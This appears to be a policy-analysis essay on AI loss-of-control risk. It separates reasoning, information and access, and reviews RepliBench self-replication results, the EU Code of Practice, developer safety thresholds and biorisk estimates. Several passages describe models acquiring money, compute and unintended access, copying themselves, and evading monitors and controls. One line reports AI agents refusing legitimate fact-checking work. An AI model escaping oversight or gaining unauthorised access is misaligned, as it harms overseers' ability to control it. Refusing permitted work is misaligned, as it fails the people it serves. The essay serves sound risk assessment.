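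They also expect people to loosen the restrictions, because a system that can do more is more useful and a company that restricts its systems may fall behind competitors that don't. This could lead to what Stix and colleagues call a *state of vulnerability*, in which a malfunction would be enough to cause loss of control because a highly capable system already has the necessary resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities, or could obtain them by itself. The malfunction might be misalignment, in which the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary fault.

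Society could reach this state because people hand over the access or because a system acquires it. In the first case, the system needs no skill at gaining access. So even someone who doubts that AI will ever be good at persuasion or intrusion has a reason to track access separately.

Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a state of vulnerability and that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. This conclusion is too strong because they do not estimate how often a sufficiently serious malfunction would occur. Many malfunctions, such as a system that stops responding, would be harmless. If the chance of a serious one were 1% a year, the probability of at least one within a century would be about 63%. At 0.01% a year, it would be about 1%. Their practical advice, which includes monitoring,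 testing and emergency plans, makes sense at either rate.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that people can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for focusing on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of better knowledge, tools and technology.

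Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. AI systems first gain power as their capabilities grow, and people then lose control of the powerful systems. They think people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have largely given up on preventing the first step and rely on *alignment*, the effort to ensure that even a very powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first step. Engineers already know how to give each user of a computer system only the access needed for a job, stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and make actions reversible.

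They also expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that distinguishing intelligence from power obscures more than it clarifies. The group, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario about a rapid rise of superintelligence, compares intelligence to size, which is also hard to define. It is unclear whether a 40-foot snake six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, the group argues, a sufficiently advanced AI would clearly be more intelligent than people.

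The group agrees that restrictions are useful while AI is close to human level. It expects superintelligent systems to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Ordinary computer security works partly because most attackers devote only limited resources to any one target. The group compares a hostile superintelligence to a national intelligence agency, against which a good password offers little protection.

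The two sides also disagree about how quickly people are giving AI systems access. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The figures measure different uses, so both could be right. Neither measures how many doctors would let a chatbot prescribe a drug without checking the prescription, which would be a much larger transfer of power.

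A later critique, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), argues that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. Powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but they can hire physicists, and an AI system could likewise hire people and other AI systems. The essay also argues that technology itself came from intelligence, and notes that the United States armed forces already use AI widely. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute goes further. According to Clark's (2025) summary in *Import AI 435*, he argues that increasingly autonomous systems will absorb power from people instead of giving it to them, even if people survive.

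Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They call their position partly prescriptive. They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly, as in an intelligence explosion.

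A better algorithm does not come with a bank account or a security clearance. But many limits outside the model consist of people and software, and the model can use its skill on both. For example, it may be able to pass a bank's identity check. Limits that should exist also have no effect until someone builds and maintains them.

The critics' argument has a similar gap. When they say that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies, they assume its skill would succeed, without estimating how often or how fast. Hiring people also takes money and someone willing to do the work. Both sides accept that a system can be capable without being powerful, but they disagree about how hard it would be for such a system to become powerful, which is partly an empirical question.

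### What tests have measured

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that existing tests provide little evidence about this. In some tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. In others, they could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. Persuading someone to do something dangerous is much harder.

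*AI is not normal technology* describes the prediction as nearly refuted. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But the participants in those debates also had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The essay also mentions people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These deaths are evidence that a chatbot may contribute to serious harm, but they do not show how often a model told to get a stranger's help would succeed, or whether a trained person would do better.

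AISI's RepliBench tests other ways of gaining access. It covers the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet: obtaining the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. The tasks include simplified versions of passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

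The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a similar pattern for two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the other tasks.

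These results support the premise that a skilled system can use what it has to gain more access. They give less support to the premise that each gain makes the next one easier, because a system can build only on the gains it keeps.

The overall percentage does not show this difference between skills. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) also estimates the ability to self-replicate by combining success rates on separate sub-tasks, and the estimate depends on how evaluators combine them. Suppose a model succeeds at four necessary stages 90%, 90%, 30% and 10% of the time. Its average is 55%, but if the stages are independent and it gets one try at each, it will complete all four only 2.4% of the time. A model that succeeds at every stage 55% of the time has the same average but would complete all four about 9% of the time.

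The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world or would try to. The model would also have to avoid detection throughout the sequence. Unlike the fixed checks in a benchmark, a real bank's checks can change when the bank notices a fraud.

The published scores are also more than a year old and probably too low for current models. In the same AISI report, models had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in a cyber range. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has completed every run on AISI's hardest range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that systems at the time could not carry out the long real-world sequences needed for loss of control. That judgement also needs checking against newer models.

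According to CSIS, during tests in 2026 OpenAI's models and other frontier models gained access that their evaluators had not intended them to have. This is stronger evidence that models can use skill to gain access than a RepliBench score is, because the limits were real. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model's access stays the same throughout a test. They need to record it at the end as well as the start, or they may credit the model's reasoning with a result that depended on extra information or tools.

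### What access costs

A simple example shows how skill and starting access can replace each other. Suppose a system has $w_0$ dollars and needs a machine that costs $W$. In each round of work it multiplies its money by $g$, which depends on its skill, and there is a chance $d$ that someone notices and closes its account for good. If $g$ is greater than 1, the number of rounds it needs is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\log (W/w_0)}{\log g} \right\rceil,$$

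where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Its chance of getting the machine is $(1-d)^n$.

The table shows this chance for a $10,000 machine when $d$ is 10%.

| System | Starting money | Rounds needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled ($g$ = 1.5) | $100 | 12 | 28% |
| More skilled ($g$ = 2) | $100 | 7 | 48% |
| Less skilled ($g$ = 1.5) | $1,000 | 6 | 53% |

In this example, all the premises of the objection hold. Money is useful, the system can use it to get more, skill speeds this up, and each gain increases the next. Yet neither system could start without money, and an extra $900 would help the less skilled system slightly more than the extra skill would. If other people became more watchful and $d$ rose to 20%, the more skilled system's chance would fall from 48% to 21%.

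Reasoning skill, information and means of action are distinct at any given moment. A system with $100 cannot buy a $10,000 machine today, however well it reasons. Over time, a system can use one to gain another, but the difficulty depends on what it starts with, what it needs and who is watching. The objection that skill can be used to gain access is a good reason to measure that difficulty, but it does not justify leaving access out of a threat model.

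On a cyber range, evaluators could give a weaker model progressively more starting access until it succeeded as often as a stronger model that started with less. The difference in starting access would show how much access the stronger model's extra skill was worth on that network. Evaluators could then repeat the comparison with active defenders, who might make the task harder for both models or mainly for the stronger one, since it had to break in further.

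Evaluators could easily measure how long each model takes to obtain information by hiding a document on a cyber range and timing the search. Persuasion is harder to measure because, although evaluators can pay volunteers to play employees, the volunteers don't risk losing a job. Evaluators also cannot ethically test what would persuade strangers to risk something they care about.

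## What safety policies and the EU Code of Practice ask developers to measure

Developers' safety policies and the European Union's code of practice determine some of what evaluators test. The policies name the abilities that call for stronger protections, and the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI law. These documents only partly separate reasoning, information and action. The EU code distinguishes skill at using a tool from access to the tool, but most of the biology thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe only a harmful result, such as a novice making a weapon. Of the three components, the documents most often leave out access to information.

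### Skill and access in the EU code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, contains the code's rules on severe risks and covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies sign the code voluntarily. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the law.

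Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk in three groups. The capabilities include long-term planning, learning new tasks, using tools and controlling physical systems. The propensities include making things up and harmfully resisting changes to the model's goals. The last group, affordances and other sources, includes access to tools, computing power and physical systems, along with the number of users and the level of human oversight. If a developer connects a model to a laboratory robot, the model's skill at operating the robot is a capability and the connection is an affordance.

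Some entries in the capabilities group combine several components. For example, "offensive cyber capabilities" depend on planning an attack, knowing about the target's software and being able to run commands.

No entry mentions access to information. A search engine would presumably count as a tool, and remembered facts as part of a capability. The code does mention training data, but its examples are about checking the data for tampering or filtering out material that could give a model undesirable propensities. A developer could therefore follow the code without finding out how much of a model's biology score came from memory and how much from reasoning.

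Affordances also drop out of several provisions that govern what a developer has to do about a risk.

| Provision | Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk (Appendix 1.3) | Named | Named | Named |
| Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | Named | Named | Named |
| Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Required | Optional | Not named |
| Exemption from security rules (Commitment 6) | Named | Not named | Not named |
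| Description of planned models (Measure 7.3) | Named | Named | Not named |
| Updates to a model's safety report (Measure 7.6) | Named | Named | Named |
| Test for a "similarly safe" model (Appendix 2.2) | Named | Named | Not named |

The omission matters most for the risk tiers, because developers use them to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Developers must define the tiers by capabilities and may add propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics", so they can take access into account but do not have to.

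The security exemption covers a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of one that anyone can already download. Leaving affordances out of this comparison is reasonable because a thief who copies a model's weights gets its skill and the facts it remembers, but not the developer's tools or contract with an automated laboratory.

### Tests with the expected tools

Appendix 3.2 comes closest to a rule about access during testing. Developers must draw out at least as much capability from a model as the relevant attackers could, and test it under the conditions in which they expect it to be used, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. Expected uses include any that the developer is planning or considering, as well as existing uses of similar models that the developer knows about and cannot rule out for its own.

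This could apply even to a company that has never sold laboratory software. If the company knows that other people connect similar models to automated laboratories, and it cannot rule out that use of its own model, testing only written answers would not satisfy the appendix.

But to learn what the tools contributed, the developer would have to run the test again without them, and the code does not require this. The closest it comes is in the glossary, under *internal validity*, which means that a test's results are accurate in its own setting. One of many suggested ways to show this is to rerun an evaluation while "varying individual parts". The examples given are the strength of the prompts and of the safeguards, but a developer could also vary the tools, the documents or the starting access.

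The code is stricter about records. Each developer must send the EU's AI Office a report describing how it ran and scored its evaluations, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across test settings. A regulator could see from these reports whether a model had a search engine or a person's help during testing. The public may not be able to, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. CSET criticises this limited disclosure.

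### When only the access differs

If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, the code exempts developers from arranging independent external evaluations of it, giving outside researchers free access to it, publishing a summary of its report and updating that report every six months.

Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for this:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
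- The model scores no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could materially increase the risk, and "no other reasonable grounds" to believe it has increased.

A developer might release a model and later offer the same model with a connection to an automated laboratory. The benchmark scores would be identical because the weights are, and the propensities and safeguards would also be the same. But the laboratory could more than double a user's chance of success, as in the earlier comparison with a novice's own lab work.

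Several clauses could still cover this difference. The laboratory connection makes a new scenario foreseeable, so the first condition is not met, and it could well count as "other reasonable grounds" under the third. The glossary defines similar models, expressly including "similarly safe" ones, as those with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. It also treats a model with different tools as a different version and applies comparisons to a single version, so the older version's approval would not automatically cover the new one. The rule for choosing the older reference model also requires the developer to know enough about that model's affordances.

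Measure 7.6, the clearest safeguard, requires developers to update a model's report when a change undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. One example it gives of such a change is "access to additional tools". A developer that makes the change deliberately has to finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the new version. If a customer connects the model to the tools instead, a separate example about changed uses and integrations applies, but only once the developer learns of the connection.

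Together, these clauses probably rule out treating the laboratory version as similarly safe, particularly since signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose. But most of the clauses depend on the developer's judgement, while the benchmark comparison produces a number that a developer in a hurry could easily give too much weight. Adding "affordances" to the third condition would remove the doubt about whether the laboratory version counts as similarly safe.

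### The developers' thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety policies and nine of them used capability thresholds. Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current on 2 December. OpenAI used version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to classify its Astra model on 1 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, Constantin had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a new version was coming. The Google DeepMind wording below comes from version 3.0 of its policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025.

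OpenAI's safety policy sets two capability levels. A model at the *High* level significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the *Critical* level creates a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it.

| Threshold | Component in the wording | What the wording takes as given |
|---|---|---|
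| OpenAI, biology, High | Only the outcome | A user with a basic technical background |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical, expert route | Only the outcome | An expert user |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical, automated route | Action | Someone can connect tools and equipment |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Mainly reasoning | "The right tools and access" |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Only the outcome | A user with a basic technical background |
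| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Reasoning and information together | A well-resourced team |
| Anthropic, AI research | Only the outcome | For one of its two tests, costs close to those of human staff |
| Google DeepMind, biological and similar weapons, level 1 | Only the outcome | Attackers with low to medium resources |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks in its table. OpenAI and Google DeepMind track capabilities in AI research, biology and cybersecurity.

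Google DeepMind's threshold is the furthest from anything an evaluator can measure directly. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Estimating expected harm requires a probability for every step of an attack, including steps that don't involve the model. Yet the company's general method is to identify the main paths to severe harm and then look for "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need.

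OpenAI's automated route to Critical includes action, but it covers what a model could do if someone connected it to equipment, whether or not anyone has. Its cyber threshold is similar. OpenAI explains it as the ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, both are absolute capabilities. Measuring these suits a company that cannot control what its customers or a thief would connect to the model, but a Critical rating does not measure how many attackers have the access.

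For the same reason, the setup error on AISI's hardest cyber range matters less for OpenAI's classification, which assumes some access, than for an estimate of real attacks. The error would matter for both if it had also made the network easier to break into than a well-protected one.

### Thresholds that separate more

Of these thresholds, Anthropic's for novel weapons comes closest to isolating one obstacle. It applies to a model that can replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". Anthropic assumes that the attackers have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, so they can already do laboratory work and buy equipment. They lack a rare specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The attackers' capacity for physical action is therefore roughly fixed, and the threshold depends on whether the model can supply what the specialist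 would.

Expertise still combines reasoning with information, some of it tacit, so a test of this threshold would have to cover a specialist's judgement about undocumented failures as well as facts from published papers. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 to track the threat more closely (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 version that METR quotes referred to substantially improving the abilities of "moderately resourced state programs" through novel designs, faster work or lower technical barriers, without identifying a main barrier.

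Anthropic's threshold for danger from misaligned models includes what the models can access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more permissions. Anthropic also recommends separate kinds of evidence: restrictions on what models can access, tests of whether they could carry out sabotage, monitoring, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive.

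Models reach the AI-research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic's example of a normal year is a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, or $3 \times 3 = 9$ times overall. Double the rate means two such years of progress in one, or $9^2 = 81$ times.

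The second test requires separating AI's contribution from the effects of hiring more people or buying more computers, but it doesn't require separating better reasoning from better tools. If progress doubled because models were permitted to start experiments without waiting for approval, Anthropic would cross the same threshold as if the models had become better scientists. The protections might reasonably differ, since the company could withdraw the permission.

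A threshold can mention information explicitly. In the wording that METR quotes, Microsoft rates a model's weapons risk as low if the model either does not answer relevant questions or gives only information that is already public. One of Meta's biology scenarios involves attackers who can reliably carry out complex laboratory protocols, and another involves attackers who can obtain what they need and scale up production. Evaluators could test the first ability with harmless materials in a laboratory, but the second would need a different kind of study.

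The thresholds also define uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for its novel weapons threshold, is the best AI models of 2023. The control group in the Active Site trial, which had the internet but no language models, roughly fits the first two. A control group for Anthropic's threshold would need access to a 2023 model such as GPT-4. With any fixed baseline, a model's help counts as uplift even if an attacker could get the same help from another developer's model today.

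### What the developers' tests cover

Most thresholds describe outcomes that nobody can safely test, so developers choose substitute tests and report them in system cards. The biology tests that Turner quotes from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card and those in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview measure the components unevenly.

| Test | What the model or user starts with | Component it mainly measures |
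|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio-Probe | A description of an experiment and a hypothesis | Reasoning with remembered facts |
| OpenAI, EUREKA-Bench | Prediction tasks in computational biology | Reasoning with remembered facts |
| OpenAI, expert search for new threats | Minimal prompts and a model without safeguards | Reasoning with remembered facts |
| OpenAI, simulated laboratory | An advanced facility with supporting resources | All three together, in simulation |
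| Anthropic, protocol writing | A biologist with PhD-level training and 16 hours | Reasoning and information, shared with the user |
| Anthropic, planning a catastrophic scenario | A biologist using the model | Reasoning and information, shared with the user |

EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent and build new methods for problems such as predicting protein stability. It scores the accuracy of a method's predictions separately from its novelty, which is useful because a model could get accurate predictions by copying a known method, or propose an original one that doesn't work. OpenAI describes the test as measuring a model's "propensity" to develop such methods, as a proxy for a capability. In the usual terms, it is a capability test, because the evaluators tell the model to develop a method.

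The amount of human help differs greatly between these tests. Nobody steered the model in the simulated laboratory after a run began, while in both of Anthropic's trials a biologist used the model and could correct it. A reader who compared the results without knowing this might credit the model with something its user contributed.

Only the simulated laboratory tests whether a model can carry out a plan, and OpenAI has no cutoff for a concerning result on it. Anthropic's protocol trial has a numerical cutoff for a notable result, but it ends before any laboratory work begins. OpenAI also calls Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory, so neither is enough by itself to establish whether a model has reached High or Critical. To judge from any of these results whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer has to make assumptions about the missing steps.

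Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates the components more clearly, arguing its case about misaligned models in stages. It claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that monitoring and restrictions, such as isolating models from other systems and reviewing their code changes, would probably limit the harm from internal use. Other claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned. A critic can accept the claim about capability and dispute the one about restrictions, which is much harder with a single overall score.

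Anthropic's rules for these reports also treat public and internal models differently. A public release requires a new risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than any Anthropic has already analysed, so giving an old model new tools might not require one. For an internal model, the requirement depends on how much risk the model adds. The regular reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

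### The case for outcomes and precaution

Anthropic argues for broad thresholds because it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety, with some flexibility in how they make it. It concedes the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Microsoft similarly says its levels are qualitative because the understanding of these risks is still developing.

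Measuring outcomes is also better for a technical reason, since a developer that set a separate minimum for each component could miss a dangerous combination. Suppose a policy called for protection only when a system could produce workable plans at least 60% of the time and carry them out at least 60% of the time. A system that just met both minimums would succeed 36% of the time. One that produced workable plans 50% of the time and carried them out 95% of the time would succeed 47.5% of the time, but the policy would not apply to it. A threshold of 36% for the overall chance of success would cover both systems.

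Developers also classify models before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra and was pausing work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and it set out stronger monitoring and security. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

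Precaution was right in this case, and waiting for certainty would have left the model with weaker safeguards for most of August. One case isn't enough to tell how often early classifications are mistaken. But a false alarm of the same length would have wasted only a few weeks and some computing power, a small loss compared with the harm from a severe cyberattack.

Anthropic reached a similar position on AI research in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report, and had committed to do the same for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The EU code also includes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data.

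Critics reply that broad thresholds leave too much to the companies. CSET cites assessments that found companies almost never define how much risk is acceptable, and that their tests of dangerous capabilities appear to lack validity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises the clearer structure but raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially for cyber. It adds that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it includes little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

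Commitments can also weaken while the thresholds stay much the same. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it thinks a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones determining how fast AI develops.

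The critics are right that an outcome threshold is only as reliable as the substitute tests used to assess it. The EU code requires risk tiers to be measurable, and nobody can directly measure whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon. This is a reason to report the substitute tests more fully, including the tools, starting access and human help in each, but the case for outcome thresholds still holds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, describes an outcome and also specifies what the attackers already have.

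Another weakness of precaution is that it gives little guidance on what to protect. A developer that cannot rule out that its model would help novices make a weapon may not know whether to filter training data, restrict search, or ask automated laboratories to screen their customers. Strengthening every safeguard is a sensible first response, but it is expensive and burdens legitimate researchers. To use narrower safeguards instead, the developer would need to know which component the model supplies and which the attacker still lacks.

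## How mixing the components distorts risk estimates

A developer deciding which safeguards to strengthen would also like to know how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose an attacker needs a workable plan, has to obtain what the plan requires, and then has to carry it out. With an AI system's help, the attacker gets the plan right with probability 0.9, obtains the materials with probability 0.5 and carries out the plan with probability 0.05, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

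$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.0225.$$

The average of the three figures is 0.48, more than twenty times as high. Averaging is misleading here because a high figure offsets a low one, whereas an excellent plan doesn't help an attacker who can't carry it out.

| Change | Chance of success | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25% | – |
| Planning becomes perfect | 2.5% | 11% higher |
| The attacker can always get the materials | 4.5% | Doubled |
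| Execution rises to 0.5 | 22.5% | Ten times as high |

A developer that tested only planning would miss the most important improvement here and detect only the least important. With different starting figures, planning could matter most, so the developer needs at least a rough figure for every step.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying success rates can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an attack has two steps, and 10% of attackers succeed at each. If success at one step has nothing to do with success at the other, 1% of attackers complete both. But perhaps one attacker in ten is highly skilled and always manages both steps, while the other nine never manage either. The success rate for each step is still 10%, but now 10% of attackers complete the attack. The general rule is

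$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

where the last term is the chance of success at $B$ among those who succeeded at $A$. It is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. With four such steps, the two answers would be 0.01% and 10%, a thousandfold difference.

The Active Site trial with laboratory novices suggests some dependence of this kind. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about four of the 153 participants would have done both, but nine did. Chance could explain part of the gap because the numbers are small, but people who were careful at one task plausibly also tended to be careful at the other.

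*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, states that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating every such connection quickly becomes impractical, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

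### When a score stands in for a risk

In the opening example, a test of written plans could measure only the 0.9. Treating its result as the risk ignores the other two factors. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers about AI and biosecurity, and its main theme is the gap between test scores and real-world risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that biology tests arguably miss the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger.

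A score may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. Chan and colleagues point out that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple statistical features, such as sequence length. They recommend checking whether the score drops sharply when evaluators control for such shortcuts.

Experts have made large changes to their risk estimates based on hypothetical test results. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

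This fivefold increase may be reasonable, since a model that matched the virologists would probably have other useful abilities too, and the specialists may have taken those into account. But the estimate depends on assumptions about who would use the model, what they would ask and whether they could do the laboratory work, and a troubleshooting score is evidence about only some of them.

Benchmark scores can still be a good reason to change one factor in an estimate. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that many test tasks no longer provide useful information about new models, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. Someone using the opening example could reasonably respond by raising the figure for planning, but if it was already 0.9, the total would hardly change.

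### Whose failure it was, and with what access

When people use a model in a trial, a poor result may be due to the people rather than the model. For example, on the molecular biology questions that Zhang and colleagues used, treating the score of novices with AI as the best model's limit would have underestimated the model's ability by about half.

People made the opposite mistake when they blamed the Active Site novices' lack of laboratory skill for failures that the reanalysis partly traced to unworkable plans. Predicting what happens next depends on the cause, because a better model could correct bad advice, while a more experienced user could avoid clumsy laboratory work even with the same model.

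Results are also misleading when applied to a setting with different access. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old example. On a test of exploiting a common type of memory flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. Other researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding software, and it succeeded 71% of the time on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A risk estimate based on the first result would have been far too low for an attacker with that software.

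An estimate can be too high for the same reason. The perfect success rates on the Zero Energy cyber range do not apply to an attacker who has not yet gained access. Tests with safeguards switched off can also overstate what an ordinary user would get from a model. Turner asked AI agents to fact-check the biosecurity review and got refusals from nearly every model, even though the work was legitimate.

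An estimate can include attackers' ability to get around a model's safeguards as a separate factor. If the model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 10%, but only one attacker in four could get around the safeguards, the average chance across all attackers would be 4%.

### Counting a barrier twice

An estimate can also be too low because it includes the same obstacle twice. Suppose an expert thinks an intruder would have an 80% chance of moving through a company's network if nobody were watching, and a 50% chance of avoiding detection. The expert therefore estimates a 40% chance of success in a real company, which already includes the risk of detection. If a risk modeler then adds "avoiding detection" as a separate step with a 50% probability, the estimate falls to 20%.

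The same thing could happen with the Active Site results. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could start virus production, so the success rate for virus production already includes the failures at cell culture. Someone who multiplied the published rates for cell culture, cloning and virus production would therefore count those failures twice. They would predict that about two people would complete all three tasks, which is even further from the nine who did.

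Tacit knowledge is especially easy to count twice in biology. An estimator might lower the chance of success because novices lack it, then multiply by a success rate from a trial of novices who also lacked it.

### What forecasters expected of the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial also provided a rare chance to check people's estimates against actual results. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The table shows their median predictions, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

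| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups of forecasters. Overall, the median forecaster overestimated the internet group's success by a factor of almost two and the AI group's by a factor of five.

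The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they expected the novices to do well even without AI. Their median predictions imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. The virologists may have misjudged the difficulty of their work for beginners more than they misjudged the AI. But the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues describe the differences between them as noisy. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

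The survey also asked how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. The 15 people who predicted the trial best had a median of 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so the trial's results may not have been the only reason the estimates converged.

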